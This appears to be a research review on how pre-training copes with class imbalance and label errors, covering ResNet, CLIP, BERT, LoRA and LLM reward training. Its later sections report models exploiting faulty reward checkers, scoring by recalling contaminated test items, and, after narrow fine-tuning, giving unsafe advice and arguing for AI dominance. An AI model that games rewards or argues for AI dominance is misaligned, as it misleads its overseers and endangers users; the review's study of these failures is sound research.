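The table shows ResNet-50 results for r = 0.004, where the largest class is about 256 times the size of the smallest. Each cell gives accuracy after balanced pre-training, then after long-tailed pre-training, with the relative gap in brackets. For the ImageNet columns, the team froze the features and trained a head on the full, balanced ImageNet. For the other columns, they fine-tuned the whole network on birds, cars, pets and aircraft and averaged the results.

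| Pre-training images | ImageNet, supervised | ImageNet, MoCo v2 | Other datasets, supervised | Other datasets, MoCo v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 116,000 | 54.3 → 52.9 (2.6%) | 50.4 → 49.5 (1.8%) | 76.6 → 75.5 (1.4%) | 80.3 → 80.2 (0.1%) |
| 87,000 | 51.6 → 49.6 (3.9%) | 43.5 → 43.2 (0.7%) | 74.7 → 73.3 (1.9%) | 79.8 → 80.1 (−0.4%) |
| 58,000 | 46.1 → 44.0 (4.6%) | 40.9 → 39.5 (3.4%) | 71.9 → 70.4 (2.1%) | 79.7 → 79.5 (0.3%) |
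| 29,000 | 40.5 → 37.3 (7.9%) | 37.0 → 36.6 (1.1%) | 67.4 → 65.8 (2.4%) | 77.4 → 77.8 (−0.5%) |
| 14,000 | 26.3 → 24.9 (5.3%) | 30.8 → 30.5 (1.0%) | 59.1 → 57.8 (2.2%) | 77.0 → 77.3 (−0.4%) |

Self-supervised pre-training had the smaller gap at every size, and on the other datasets its gap was effectively zero. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10 with SimSiam, whose accuracy fell only from 82.0% to 81.4% at an imbalance ratio of 100.

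Imbalance harmed both methods much less than a shortage of images did. Supervised pre-training lost 28 points on ImageNet when the balanced set was cut from 116,000 images to 14,000, but it never lost more than 3.2 points from imbalance.

Imbalance in the pre-training data harmed supervised pre-training more on ImageNet, the source of the pre-training images, than on the other datasets. Faults in pre-training data are therefore sometimes easier to see on familiar images. But ImageNet accuracy would still be a poor way to choose between the methods, because with 116,000 images, supervised pre-training led by about 4 points on ImageNet and trailed by about 4 on the other datasets.

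Liu and colleagues also tried a remedy that estimates, without using labels, which images are unusual and regularises the network more strongly on them. This raised MoCo v2's average on the other datasets from 80.3% to 81.4%. A balanced set of the same size gave only 80.2%, so the remedy seems to help generally rather than undo harm from imbalance.

### A three-class example

Why would labels make imbalance worse? Liu and colleagues suggest that supervised training learns only what separates the common classes, while self-supervised training also learns other ways in which their images vary, some of which help with rare classes. They prove this for a simple case with two common classes and a rare one. Each image is a point in d dimensions, and e₁ and e₂ are two perpendicular directions of length 1:

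- common class 1: x = e₁ − qτe₂ + ρξ
- common class 2: x = −e₁ − qτe₂ + ρξ
- rare class 3: x = e₂ + ρξ

Here q is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and ξ is random noise with a variance of 1 in every dimension. Direction e₁ separates the two common classes. Direction e₂ identifies the rare class but does not separate the common ones, because both vary along it in the same way.

The theorem sets τ = d^(1/5) and ρ = d^(−1/5), and allows at most d^(1/5) rare examples. With d = 100,000, τ is 10, ρ is 0.1, and there are at most ten rare examples.

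The supervised network finds the smallest weights that fit every training example with a fixed margin. It needs e₁ for the common classes. It could use e₂ for the rare class, but fitting the noise takes smaller weights. The noise is small in each dimension, but its total length is about 0.1 × √100,000, or 32, while the useful signal has length 1. Raising the scores of all ten rare examples by 1 takes a weight vector of length about 1 along e₂, but only about √10/32, or 0.1, along the noise in those examples. The network therefore fits the ten examples individually, and what it learns from them doesn't help it classify new images of the rare class.

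The self-supervised method adds small random changes to each point and learns features that agree across the altered copies. In this linear case, it finds the directions along which the data have the largest average squared size. The average squared size is about 1 along e₁, τ²/2 = 50 along e₂, and 0.01 along a typical noise direction. The method therefore learns e₁ and e₂ from the common classes, and a new head can use e₂ to recognise the rare class.

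The theorem shows that, as d grows, the supervised features capture almost none of e₂, while the self-supervised features capture almost all of it. The supervised part of the bound shrinks only as d^(−1/10), which is still 0.32 at d = 100,000, so the result applies mainly in very high dimensions. It also depends on the common classes varying strongly along the direction needed to classify the rare class.

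The team built a similar situation from CIFAR-10 images. Five common classes had 5,000 images each, with the labelled object in the left half and a random CIFAR-10 image in the right. Five rare classes had ten images each, with a blank left half and the labelled object on the right. After pre-training, a head trained on 25,000 images of the rare classes reached 70.1% with SimCLR features and 44.3% with supervised ones. But the random right halves came from all ten original classes, so about half of them would have shown the "rare" objects, and SimCLR had in effect trained on thousands of unlabelled pictures of them. The test shows that labels can make a network ignore useful content, but not that a network can learn to recognise rare objects from common ones alone.

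### Why CLIP tolerates imbalance

CLIP uses captions as labels, yet Wen and colleagues found that, compared with a supervised network, its accuracy on a class depends less on how common the class is. They trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch and changed one factor at a time.

Training CLIP on richer captions, which combined titles, descriptions and tags, made it more accurate and less biased towards common classes. With captions made only from class names, such as "a photo of a cat", much of this benefit disappeared, but CLIP's predictions were still less biased than those of a supervised network.

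The remaining difference came largely from the number of classes each image is compared with at once. A supervised network compares every image with all 1,000 ImageNet classes, whereas CLIP compares it only with the captions in the current batch. A batch of 1,024 images contained about 600 classes. When Wen and colleagues gave a supervised network a smaller, changing set of candidate classes, its bias fell to about the level of CLIP with simple captions, and sets of about 100 classes worked best.

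This could help because, in the earlier example, every cat and dog image lowers the "truck" score. If "truck" is usually a candidate only when the batch contains a truck, most of those images no longer lower it.

Web images alone did not protect CLIP from bias, and their extreme imbalance made it more biased. Greater variety within each class reduced the bias, though CLIP then needed more data to reach the same accuracy. Accuracy rose and bias fell as the training set grew from about 100,000 to 3.26 million images. CLIP also gained from captions about things outside the 1,000 classes, which a supervised network could not use because they had no class label.

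CLIP still does worse on rare classes on average, but its accuracy on them varies widely. Wen and colleagues found 29 ImageNet classes with fewer than ten matching captions in YFCC-15M, and a CLIP model trained on that dataset scored at least 50% on 12 of them. Some of these classes may be more common than they appear, since the count misses images whose captions use other words. In a stricter test, they cut some classes to a single training image. CLIP failed on those classes when trained from scratch. It did well only when it used the text network from an earlier CLIP model, which had been trained on far more data.

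Imbalance can also harm pre-training that uses no labels. DINO, a self-supervised method that sorts images into groups it learns, averaged 60.8% on 12 target datasets after pre-training on ImageNet, but 56.7% after pre-training on a larger, very imbalanced set of web images. Using a random subset of the groups at each step raised the web-image average to 60.0%. The same idea had helped supervised networks, so imbalance was probably a large part of the problem, though web images also differ from ImageNet's in other ways.

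### Bias inherited through the weights

A fine-tuned network can be exposed to imbalance in both its pre-training data and its target data, and the two need not favour the same classes. In *Rethinking the Bias of Foundation Model under Long-tailed Distribution*, Jiahao Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) call unequal class sizes in the target set "data imbalance". They call the effect of unequal class sizes in the pre-training set "parameter imbalance". This effect reaches the new task only through the weights.

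CLIP's training data are not public, so the team estimated the class shares by finding those that gave the lowest loss on balanced validation images when used to correct CLIP's scores. They then fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet-LT by training a small number of added weights, and grouped the classes both by number of target images and by estimated pre-training share. All the methods in the table use logit adjustment.

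| Adjustment | Most target images | Fewest target images | Highest pre-training share | Lowest pre-training share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning, adjusted for pre-training shares | 70.2% | 68.9% | 83.6% | 53.8% |
| Fine-tuned, then adjusted for target shares | 79.7% | 73.3% | 88.1% | 65.3% |
| The two models above, combined | 79.8% | 74.1% | 88.3% | 65.3% |
| Fine-tuned with both adjustments in the loss | 80.2% | 72.0% | 88.1% | 65.3% |

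With both adjustments in the loss, the gap between classes with many and few target images was 8 points, but the gap between classes with high and low estimated pre-training shares was 23 points. Researchers usually group classes only by number of target images, which would miss the larger gap.

When most of the weights are frozen, data imbalance mainly distorts the new classifier, and logit adjustment corrects that. Parameter imbalance, by contrast, is in the frozen weights that produce the features. Suppose CLIP was trained on few pictures of a dog breed and recognises it only by its head. If the head is hidden, the features may resemble those of several other breeds. Raising the breed's score would classify some of these images correctly, but it would also mislabel other dogs, because the adjustment adds no information about the body.

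Measurements of the features support this. Jiahao Chen and colleagues classified test images by their nearest neighbours in feature space, which tests the features without the trained classifier. Accuracy was 71.3% with ordinary cross-entropy and also with both adjustments in the loss, so the adjustments had hardly changed the features. Correcting the scores after training did not help classes with low estimated pre-training shares either.

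The estimate is the weak point because it comes from CLIP's outputs. A class could appear rare because it is hard to recognise or has an ambiguous name. Wen and colleagues, who counted captions directly, found only a weak link between a class's frequency and CLIP's accuracy on it. They suspect that some of the remaining differences come from ImageNet itself, which has separate classes called "sunglass" and "sunglasses". As a check, Jiahao Chen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from random weights on ImageNet-LT. Its accuracy did not decline as the estimated share fell, which suggests that the low-share classes are not simply harder for every network. But this does not show that they were rare in CLIP's training data.

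More target images of the affected classes might help, though the evidence is slight. On versions of a scene dataset, accuracy was 51.2% when the target set favoured classes with low estimated shares of the pre-training data, and 50.8% when it favoured the same classes as pre-training. A balanced target set gave 53.6%.

As a remedy, the team fine-tuned three CLIP models pre-trained on different data and averaged their outputs, so that one model can recognise a dog by its body when another relies on its head. This reached 79.6% accuracy on ImageNet-LT, compared with 77.1% for the original CLIP alone, but took three times the computation. Averaging several networks usually raises accuracy anyway, so the gain is weak evidence that inherited bias caused the errors.

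## Does the same hold for language models?

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, copes well with random label errors but badly with rare classes. Its pre-training includes filling in hidden words in sentences, much as MAE fills in hidden patches of images. Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, tested both problems on named-entity recognition, in which a network marks the names in a text and classifies each one, for example as a person or a place.

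### Three phases of fine-tuning

Tänzer and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on CoNLL03, a standard set of news sentences, after randomly permuting up to 50% of the training labels, and tracked its F1 score. In the first phase, which they call fitting, training and validation scores rose quickly. In the second, settling, both stayed almost level for several epochs. In the third, memorisation, BERT learned the wrong labels and its validation score fell.

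With 30% of labels corrupted, the validation score in the settling phase was only 0.9% lower than with clean labels. In this phase, BERT predicted the true class for most wrongly labelled words, so its agreement with the wrong labels was below chance. After four epochs, a simple threshold on the loss separated wrong labels from correct ones with an F1 of 94% at 10% corruption and 98% at 50%.

Tänzer and colleagues also trained the same architecture from random weights. It scored lower overall and had no settling phase, because its fit to the wrong labels improved continuously. It also forgot more of the training examples it had learned. On CoNLL03, it later misclassified 9.9% of them at least once, compared with 3.0% for pre-trained BERT. The paper does not report tuning the settings separately for random weights, so the comparison may favour pre-training.

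RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two later language models, went through the same three phases as BERT. But pre-training alone does not guarantee a settling phase. A network pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 with the same optimiser and settings started memorising immediately.

### When a class has 25 examples

For the second test, the team kept only between 5 and 95 of the sentences that mentioned places. BERT needed about 25 examples to begin predicting the class and about 100 to predict it fairly well. On a set of biomedical texts, it needed almost 50 to begin predicting the class.

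With fewer examples, BERT's training score for the class stayed about as high, but its validation score fell. It had fitted the few sentences it was given without learning to recognise other places. Neither random errors nor rare classes give the network a pattern it sees often, so learning mainly from frequent patterns helps it avoid fitting random errors but also makes rare classes harder to learn.

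A score over all classes can hide this failure. Take an invented text of 10,000 words with 1,000 one-word names, of which 20 belong to a rare kind. A network finds 900 of the other 980 names, marks 80 ordinary words as names, and misses all 20 rare ones:

F1 = 2 × 900 / (2 × 900 + 80 + 100) = 90.9%

If it had found all 20, F1 would be 92.0%. Missing the whole class lowers F1 by about one point and the share of words labelled correctly only from 98.4% to 98.2%. If there are four kinds of name and the other three have equal F1 scores, macro F1 is 69%, which makes the failure obvious.

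Tänzer and colleagues partly fixed the problem by changing the classifier. Their model, ProtoBERT, averages the features of each class's examples and assigns a word to the class with the nearest average. With 15 training sentences that mentioned places, its F1 for the place class was 40 points higher than ordinary BERT's. ProtoBERT starts from the same pre-trained weights, so those weights did not make the class impossible to learn. But it also samples rare classes more often during training, which may account for some of the gain.

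The rare-class test shows that pre-trained BERT needs a minimum number of examples. The test was not repeated with random weights, so it does not show whether a randomly initialised network would need more.

### Does the robustness survive realistic errors?

*Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* (Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues, 2022) compared artificial label errors with errors made by simple labelling rules, such as labelling a headline "Africa" if it names an African country. The experiments used AG-News, a set of English news articles in four classes, and headlines in Hausa and Yorùbá, two West African languages. The table gives test accuracy when training stopped at the best score on validation labels as unreliable as the training labels, and when it continued until the loss stopped falling.

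| Dataset | Errors | Share wrong | Clean labels | Wrong labels, stopped early | Wrong labels, not stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | Symmetric | 40% | 94.4% | 92.4% | 84.5% |
| AG-News | Symmetric | 70% | 94.4% | 85.5% | 43.8% |
| AG-News | Pair | 40% | 94.4% | 92.3% | 76.1% |
| Yorùbá | Labelling rules | 33% | 74.5% | 64.7% | 63.9% |
| Hausa | Labelling rules | 50% | 83.6% | 47.0% | 47.0% |

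BERT's accuracy fell by 9 points when 70% of the AG-News labels were wrong at random, but by 37 points when the labelling rules got 50% of the Hausa labels wrong. Early stopping raised accuracy by 42 points in the first case and did not help in the second, which suggests that BERT learned the rules' mistakes along with the real pattern. The losses on individual examples fit this explanation, because they separated right from wrong labels much less well on the Hausa headlines than on AG-News.

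AG-News and Hausa differ in more than the pattern of their label errors. AG-News has 108,000 training examples and Hausa has 2,045. In one Hausa class, "Nigeria", wrong labels also outnumber right ones, which would defeat most methods. Adding random errors to the correct Hausa labels at the same rate would have isolated the effect of the pattern, but Zhu and colleagues did not do this. Correction methods did not solve the problem either. Accuracy on Hausa was 46.6% even when the team supplied the true corruption matrix.

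Human errors can do as much damage. *Handling Realistic Label Noise in BERT Text Classification* (Agro and Aldarmaki, 2023) used disagreements between annotators to create plausible mistakes in a dataset of tweets with each word tagged by part of speech, and in SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

| Share of wrong labels | Tweets | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.0% | 85.0% |
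| 10% | 82.1% | 84.8% |
| 20% | 74.5% | 83.8% |
| 30% | 73.0% | 82.0% |

On the tweets, performance fell by 9 points with 10% wrong labels and by 17 points with 20%. A network that reproduced the annotators' mistakes on new text would lose about that much. On SNLI, BERT lost only 3 points at the highest rate of wrong labels. Agro and Aldarmaki suggest that many SNLI examples are ambiguous, so the "wrong" label is often defensible. SNLI also has about 30 times as many training examples as the tweet dataset.

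BERT's robustness to random errors therefore does not reliably extend to realistic ones. None of these experiments with realistic errors included a randomly initialised BERT, so pre-training may still have helped.

### Training only a few weights

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning leaves a network less capacity to memorise. *Towards Robust and Generalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Noisy Label Learning* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2024) compares it with full fine-tuning of BERT on SST-5 (film reviews in five grades) and BANKING77 (customers' questions in 77 classes). The paper reports peak accuracy and average accuracy over the last few epochs, shown here in that order.

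| Dataset | Errors | Full fine-tuning, peak / late | LoRA, peak / late |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-5 | 60% symmetric | 47.9% / 35.5% | 48.2% / 46.1% |
| SST-5 | 60% dependent on the text | 44.8% / 38.9% | 44.2% / 39.8% |
| BANKING77 | 60% symmetric | 78.2% / 58.5% | 81.9% / 77.5% |
| BANKING77 | 40% class-dependent | 66.9% / 54.6% | 64.5% / 61.8% |

With clean labels, the two methods were within 0.2 points of each other on both datasets. With symmetric label errors, LoRA was 11 points better late in training on SST-5 and 19 points better on BANKING77, but its advantage at the peak was much smaller, so it mainly helps when a network trains for too long. When the errors depended on the text, the late advantage on SST-5 shrank to 0.9 points.

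The limited capacity also made the parameter-efficient methods fit correctly labelled examples less well when wrong ones were present. Kim and colleagues' remedy, CleaR, uses each example's loss to estimate the probability that its label is correct. It then uses the added weights in each layer with roughly that probability, so examples with suspicious labels change them less. With 60% symmetric errors on BANKING77, CleaR raised LoRA's accuracy late in training from 77.5% to 83.5%.

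### Larger models, and the missing comparison

Researchers rarely compare a large language model with a copy of the same architecture trained from random weights on the same task, partly because the copy would have to learn the language from a few thousand examples. Without that comparison, studies of large models show how pre-trained models respond to bad data but not how much pre-training helps.

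*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) covers GPT-2 (124 million weights), Qwen2 (500 million) and Llama-2 (7 billion). The researchers fine-tuned all of GPT-2's weights and used a form of LoRA for the other two. The tasks were judging whether reviews are positive, answering questions about a passage, and translating English into French. To corrupt the labels, they flipped review ratings or substituted unrelated answers or translations. The scores below are accuracy, F1 and BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation.

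| Task | Model | Before fine-tuning | All correct | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | GPT-2 | 0.1 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| Reviews | Qwen2 | 70.0 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Reviews | Llama-2 | 1.1 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |
| Questions | GPT-2 | 8.1 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 32.6 | 31.6 |
| Questions | Qwen2 | 41.0 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 |
| Questions | Llama-2 | 20.0 | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 |
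| Translation | GPT-2 | 0.3 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Translation | Qwen2 | 18.3 | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 42.7 |
| Translation | Llama-2 | 16.6 | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 50.4 |

With 40% of the ratings flipped, Qwen2 classified reviews less accurately than it had before any fine-tuning. Translation by the two larger models hardly got worse. Spelling or grammar mistakes in the input text did far less harm than wrong labels, changing every score but one by less than 3 points. The exception was an 8-point gain for GPT-2 that appeared at only one error rate.

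Single results in this table are unreliable. Llama-2 answered questions better after training with 40% wrong answers than with 30%. When the researchers repeated its training on reviews with 40% of labels flipped, using three other random seeds, accuracy was 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%. The flipped labels may also have been more damaging than random ones. GPT-2's 75.5% matches a run in which the researchers chose influential training examples to flip, while flipping random examples gave 82.3%. LoRA did not protect GPT-2 in this setting, where the model reached 73.9% with it.

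To see what changed inside the models, the researchers compared networks fine-tuned on clean and corrupted data, layer by layer. Let A and B be tables of the two networks' features, with one row per test example and each column centred on zero. Their similarity is

CKA = ‖BᵀA‖² / (‖AᵀA‖ × ‖BᵀB‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The value is 1 if the two networks arrange the examples in the same way, even if one arrangement is a rotated or resized copy of the other.

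The early layers usually stayed similar, and the later layers, which hold more information about the task, changed most. Attention, which determines how much each word draws on the others, changed little. Networks trained on clean data with different seeds had a similarity of at least 0.89, compared with a reported 0.11 to 0.42 for those trained on corrupted data. In Qwen2's last layer, after training with 40% flips, similarity was 0.26 for reviews whose predicted rating changed and 0.61 for those whose predicted rating did not, so the features had shifted even where accuracy did not fall.

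### Wrong rewards

Many recent models also learn from rewards. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to a problem, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 if not. A common method, GRPO, scores each answer against its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If 4 of 16 answers earn the reward, each of those 4 has an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others has −0.58. Training makes the rewarded answers more likely and the others less likely. If no answer earns the reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A randomly initialised language model would almost never write a correct answer, so it would learn almost nothing from this kind of training.

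Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards. If the program rewards wrong answers with probability ρ⁺ and rejects right ones with probability ρ⁻, regardless of what else the answers contain, then

average reward = ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) × true reward

Random errors therefore shrink the difference in average reward between right and wrong answers, but don't reverse it as long as the two error probabilities add up to less than 1. If 40% of rewards are flipped, a fifth of the difference remains. In one cited study, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, when the rewards for 40% of the questions were flipped, and 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, so tolerance for errors depends heavily on the pre-trained model.

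Errors that a model can exploit are far worse. In another experiment, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6% when a checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python". Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate, and the BERT experiments show the same pattern.

Some researchers had reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned almost as much from entirely wrong reference answers as from right ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked those wrong answers and found that at least 16.4% were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and the checker had missed equivalent ways of writing others. When they removed the right answers and trained the model again, it scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than a model trained on correct answers, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on two sets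 of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

The wrong answers had come from the same model, so it could easily reproduce them. With them, its average reward during training was 149% higher than with correct answers, so the training reward was a misleading measure of progress. Five modified training methods did not solve the problem when half the answers were wrong.

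Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of human errors, using 600 examples in which a model must turn a question into a database query. They found and corrected mistakes in 372 of them. Five models with 32 to 685 billion weights were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones.

A second kind of contamination concerns the test data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that training with random or wrong rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 but barely helped or even harmed a Llama model. The paper attributes the difference to Qwen having seen test problems during pre-training. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) adds evidence that, during training with meaningless rewards, a contaminated model assigned higher probability to the answers but lower probability to the problems. In such cases, a higher score reflects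 recall of the test rather than better reasoning.

Recall may be only part of the explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training on strings of random tokens with random rewards, neither of which contains information about correct answers. The results differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The paper suggests that random rewards can strengthen useful behaviour that the prompt already draws out of the pre-trained model.

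### Harm outside the task

Training on wrong answers can also change what a model does on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (Ouyang, T and Jin, 2025) describes earlier experiments in which models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave unsafe advice and argued for AI dominance. A test of coding accuracy would not detect these changes.

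The effect can be large. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models, fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports material, with 168 prompts from outside those fields. Between 26.8% and 34.5% of their answers were misaligned. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) explains that the prompts must come from outside the field because a model trained on risky financial advice will naturally give more of it when asked how to make money quickly.

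Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples about code, finance, health or law, with 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the answers wrong, and measured task performance and misalignment separately. According to their description of the graphs, task performance was worst when 90% of the answers were wrong and improved sharply when that share fell to 75%. Misalignment became noticeable only above 75% wrong answers, and did not appear for code.

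The paper contradicts itself about smaller shares of wrong answers. Its results section calls the effect of 10% to 25% insignificant, but its conclusion describes a dramatic drop in both performance and safety at 10%. The baseline is also GPT-4o without fine-tuning, not GPT-4o fine-tuned on 6,000 correct answers, so the experiment cannot separate the harm of wrong answers from the effect of fine-tuning itself, and it does not establish a safe share of errors.

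It does show that models with better task scores can be more misaligned. When most answers were wrong, models trained on subtle errors performed better on the task than models trained on obvious ones, but in finance and law they were also more misaligned.

Training length seems to matter here too. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. The models learned their task before they became misaligned, and stopping early usually avoided the misalignment while keeping more than 90% of task performance. This order resembles the one seen with wrong labels, but a validation score on the task would not show when to stop.

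Low rates of misalignment are hard to interpret. In *Position* (2026), models fine-tuned on harmless statements of taste still gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 5.9% of the time, about as often as some models trained on deliberately bad data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour in eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets, and also found that similar overall rates could hide very different behaviour.
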